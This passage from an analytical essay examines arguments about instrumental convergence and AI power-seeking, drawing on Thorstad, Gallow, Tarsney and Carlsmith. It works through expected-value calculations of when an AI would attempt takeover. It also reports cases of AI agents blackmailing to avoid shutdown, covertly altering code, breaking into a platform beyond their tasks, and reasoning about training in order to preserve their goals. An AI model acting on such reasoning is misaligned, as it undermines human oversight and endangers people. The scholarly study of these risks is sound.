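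On designer neutrality, Thorstad points out that someone has to choose how much weight the agent gives each region in the Bit Universe. Designers could easily give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it. This objection is too quick, because an agent that cares a great deal about the human region still wants as many 1s there as possible, which may be nothing like what the inhabitants want. Getting the agent to care about the right things in the region is harder than setting how much it cares about the region.

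He also suggests some simple fixes. The agent could estimate the probability that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or by its square. Suppose that seizing resources has a utility of 1,000 and a probability of 0.1, while a harmless alternative has a utility of 50 and a probability of 1. Multiplying by the probability reduces the utility of seizure to 100, so the agent still prefers it. Squaring the probability reduces it to 10, so the agent chooses the alternative, but it would Still choose seizure if the original utility were 10,000. Thorstad also suggests that the agent could ignore any act whose probability falls below a threshold, which avoids this problem. Both rules depend on honest and accurate estimates, and on training that makes the agent follow them.

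### Turner's reassessment

Turner has since criticized his own early work. On 16 May 2023, about eighteen months before Thorstad's working paper, he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He thinks the mistake was to treat reward as the agent's goal. During training, reward strengthens some of a system's tendencies and weakens others, and the trained system need not have reward as its goal, or even represent it.

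Thorstad draws a similar distinction when he discusses the wise fool problem. He says the function that training rewards can differ from any function the trained system learns to pursue. Turner's reassessment supports that part of the challenge. It also strengthens the objection about inertness, because a count of reward functions shows little about agents' goals without an account of how training on a reward function produces those goals. It doesn't support the Dreamland argument or imply that trained systems will have good values. If anything, it makes their goals harder to predict from the rewards that designers choose.

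Turner adds in his note that his sequel with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically. Thorstad discusses the sequel only briefly. He replies that its conjecture about advanced agents goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved, and that even the conjecture covers only systems trained by reinforcement learning.

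## What must be assumed about an AI's goals

If the rewards that designers choose are a poor guide to what a trained system will want, one response is to assume nothing about its goals and ask what it would probably do. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis in this way. Gallow thinks it reasonable to doubt that such a system would have desires at all, or that training it for a task would give it arbitrary ones. But he grants both assumptions to test whether Bostrom's conclusion would then follow.

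### An agent with random desires

Gallow calls his superintelligent agent Sia. Her desires give a number to every way the world might turn out, and she chooses the act with the highest expected value. Someone who knows nothing about her desires treats them as a random draw that meets three conditions:

- On average, every outcome satisfies her equally well.
- An outcome is as likely to beat that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
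- Learning how much she wants one outcome reveals nothing about how much she wants another.

An outcome here includes the choice that led to it, so Sia can care about how a result came about. Gallow defends this with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and could pause to repurpose humanity's atoms. He says nobody should rule out in advance that the agent would prefer to keep calculating.

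In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, provided that the values she assigns to outcomes all come from the same bell curve. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it tends to be middling and is less often the highest. Suppose two acts each have one certain outcome and a third is a coin toss between two others. Sia then chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the other acts about 35%. If the third act had so many possible outcomes that its value was almost exactly average, she would still choose it about 25% of the time, because both alternatives are worse than average that often.

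Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom predicted. In his example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them, after which she will certainly choose a. The possible outcomes are therefore a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with her new ones. If the numbers for all three come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. She therefore keeps her desires two times out of three, just as the agent in the earlier six-way table preferred the room with two places to stay over shutdown.

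If Sia cared only about getting a or b, the bias would be stronger. Half the time she would prefer b and keep her desires, and half the time she would prefer a and not mind whether she kept them. If she settled those ties by tossing a coin, she would keep her desires 75% of the time.

Keeping a goal isn't the best way to serve it in every decision. Gallow describes a Sia who wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one changes her back, so she serves her original goal best by letting it change.

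In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. This argument has less force against Gallow's calculation, in which Sia judges the change in advance, by her current desires. An AI system built to plan that way would show the bias whether or not rationality requires it.

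The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. Each day she can take that day's prize or wait, but if she waits until the tenth day, she has to take the prize offered then. If each prize is equally likely to be the one she wants most, there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result about keeping options open.

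### Survival, resources and the missing action

An agent that likes to have choices can favour a path with many possible choices on it even though the path may kill it. Gallow gives the example of a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most three rounds, she has four possible plans: take the safe option in the first, second or third round, or play all three. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she plays in the first round 75% of the time, because three of the four plans begin that way. Her bias against leaving things to chance would lower this figure somewhat but would not change the conclusion.

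Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she will choose once she is cleverer. Gathering resources takes time, and an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse by stopping to gather them. Gallow points out that anyone who replies that a superintelligence could get resources at very little cost is assuming something about Sia's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want.

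He is equally cautious about human extinction, since a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices. A bias towards an act also doesn't make it likely. For example, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either.

The weak point in this part of his case is that none of his worked examples involves anything like acquiring a resource. Money and energy are useful because their owner can decide later what to spend them on. Suppose that Sia can either set off at once for one of two islands, or first collect fuel and then choose among ten. Even if she cares whether she stopped for fuel, ten of the twelve possible outcomes involve collecting it. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 83% chance that she collects it. A tool that only makes one particular result more likely has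 no such advantage, because an agent with random desires is as likely to want to avoid that result as to want it.

So a bias towards flexible resources can follow from Gallow's own result about choices. He allows that the two may overlap in particular decisions, but he can't say how often, because he assigns probabilities only to Sia's desires, not to the decisions she might face. He has therefore shown that randomly chosen desires don't guarantee a general bias towards resources, but not that such a bias would be rare in practice. A defender of Bostrom still has to explain why Sia would take fuel that people need, since she could lose some of the islands in a conflict with its owners.

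### Thorstad's "nothing from nothing"

Thorstad's 2026 paper builds on Gallow's results. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", he takes them to show that nobody can establish dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what AI agents are like and what motivates them. His Dreamland example and his remarks on language models suggest that some of these assumptions would have to cover the system's architecture, and his objection about reassigned rewards suggests that some would have to cover its capacity to learn and its training environment.

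This is a fair use of Gallow, who ends by calling for empirical work on which desires, if any, future systems will have. But the same principle limits how reassuring Gallow's results are, because they concern an agent with random desires. If training gives real systems other kinds of desires, those systems could be safer or more dangerous than Sia.

### Tarsney on near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks we can infer a good deal about how an agent will behave even if we don't know its goals. His random agent has to meet weaker conditions than Sia. We can't favour any outcome in advance or rule out any set of goals, and the agent can't be indifferent between all outcomes, but learning how much it wants one outcome may tell us how much it wants another. He measures power by the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. If one situation offers everything another does and more,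 the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first also widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will run at least a small risk to get there.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of "power" make it trivially useful, and compared power an agent can get without giving anything up to birthday candles it can get the same way. Tarsney replies that his results predict what an agent would give up for power, as well as its preference for power when it has to give up nothing.

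Tarsney's strongest case is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent values its favourite outcome at 1, a failed bid for power at 0 and a quiet life at 0.5. It will bid for absolute power if its chance of success is above 50%. If it values the quiet life at 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting what agents do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, and less useful in a world like the present one, where nobody has a realistic chance of it and trying is risky.

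This bears directly on the difference of degree between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

But Tarsney's strongest results depend on describing outcomes so that an agent can reach the same one with or without seeking power. Gallow includes the choice that led to an outcome in the outcome itself. Then no option ever offers everything another does, because no amount of power can give an agent a world in which it never seized power. For example, an agent that wants people to go on governing themselves wants something that a takeover can't give it. Only Tarsney's weakest result still applies, in which options are compared after swapping the names of outcomes. It shows only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option. Tarsney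 recognises that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are distinguished finely enough. He also considers agents with an aversion to seeking power, but suggests that, for someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences, an attraction to it is just as likely.

He doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be random, and he allows that they might dislike power or use it well. Power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever any of the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But he thinks power must be at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

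### Carlsmith on options and motives

In a later essay series, "How do we solve the alignment problem?", Carlsmith writes that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now says one has to compare an AI system's best plan for seizing power, all things considered, with the best thing it could do instead, rather than just find some part of its motivation that power would serve.

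Carlsmith's framework has three sets of conditions. The system must act on plans, and the plans it considers must include seizing power. It must care about results far enough ahead to make use of the power. And seizing power must be worthwhile by the system's own standards, which depends on its chance of success, how satisfied it would be without the power, how much it values the power, how much it objects to what it would have to do to get it, and how bad it would consider failure. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce systems that meet the first two sets of conditions, or come close. He thinks it much less clear that seizing power would be worthwhile for them.

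An example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose that a system values its ordinary work at 30, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −100, and that it subtracts 20 for the lying and violence involved in either case. If the chance of success is 50%, an attempt has an expected value of −20, so the system continues its ordinary work. If the chance is 99%, the expected value is 78, so the system attempts takeover.

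Carlsmith uses this to explain why the argument seemed so easy in older writing on AI risk. Much of that writing described a superintelligence that could easily take over by many different routes. Such a system has little reason to fear failure, and if it dislikes one route it can look for another. Even a mild preference for power would then be enough to motivate a takeover. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if progress were very fast. But he considers it far from certain, because other AI systems nearly as capable would already exist and could help to contain it. He adds that takeover might be just as easy for several systems, acting together or independently.

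This is the best answer to Thorstad's bank robbery example, because it explains how an agent's scruples could stop mattering. A system that objects to violence might find a peaceful way to take control. But if it objects to ruling over people, no method of takeover would avoid that objection. If the system in the example disliked ruling over people so much that it valued success at only 10, it would keep working even if takeover were certain to succeed and had no other downside. Carlsmith's framework allows for this, so the remaining question is whether training will give AI systems a strong enough objection to takeover itself.

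### The argument from misalignment

The main reason for thinking that it won't is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. It has two premises:

- Misaligned Deployment: humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
- Misaligned Disempowerment: there are several values, such as power, that misaligned agents would probably pursue to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

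Catastrophic Goal Pursuit follows if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. Thorstad points out that a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. So the argument needs a stronger sense of "misaligned", and he offers two. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

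Suppose a good agent would count disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and success at its task as a gain of 10. An agent that counted the loss as 5 would be underweighting it, and one that counted success as a gain of 2,000 would be swamping it. Both would accept disempowerment to succeed at the task. An agent that counted the loss as 500 would also be underweighting it badly, but would still refuse. Underweighting is therefore dangerous only when the agent could gain more than the reduced loss, whereas swamping by definition means that the gain outweighs the loss.

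Defenders of Misaligned Deployment give three reasons for concern. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Second, a system may learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One system that learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. Third, bad goals may be hard to detect, especially if the system has reason to hide them.

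Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some extent, but not that it will happen as much as the argument requires. The examples mostly involve very simple systems, he says, while language models have a good understanding of morality and of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

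This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because GPT-4o was only answering a question, one option was obviously monstrous, and the model had nothing to gain by choosing that option. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a model's ability to explain the consequences of an act from the influence those consequences have when it acts. A model could be able to explain the consequences but be little influenced by them, particularly after a long effort to overcome an obstacle.

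Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about hoarding keys, and it rejected the idea because the game gives points for opened chests, not for keys. That answer is right, but it is based on the score, and an agent that reasons this way will do what people want only where the score rewards it.

### Newer evidence

Simulations give some support to the distinction between knowing and acting. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models, working as autonomous agents in high-stakes scenarios, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In similar experiments reported a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. These case studies use invented situations, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

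The most serious case outside a simulation came a month after Thorstad's paper. According to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how a test was scored.

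This counts against any assumption that a capable model which understands the limits of its task will respect them. It also fits Goal Pursuit, since the agents sought access and information as means to something else. But it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents' apparent aim was narrow and didn't require power over humanity. The agents also came from a single developer, so they are a poor sample of "a wide range of intelligent agents". They did give a test score more weight than the limits on their task, which is swamping on a small scale, but this doesn't show how much harm they would have accepted for it.

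There is also a different kind of evidence, about whether models try to preserve their goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that a language model they tested at the safety organisation Apollo Research occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that developers might use its outputs for training, and took this into account in deciding what to do. For example, it considered that a misaligned act now could make similar acts more likely later. The worry is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals and pursue them afterwards.

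This looks like the bias towards preserving desires that Gallow derives, but the cause may be different. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from the model trying, during training, to work out what would earn reward. If they are right, this behaviour supports Thorstad's view that predictions about AI behaviour need assumptions about training, though not his optimism about what training will produce. It is weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit than the break-in, because the model wasn't seeking power over anyone and seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developers intended. But it makes mistakes in training more worrying, since a model that reasons this way about a bad goal could make that goal harder to find and correct.
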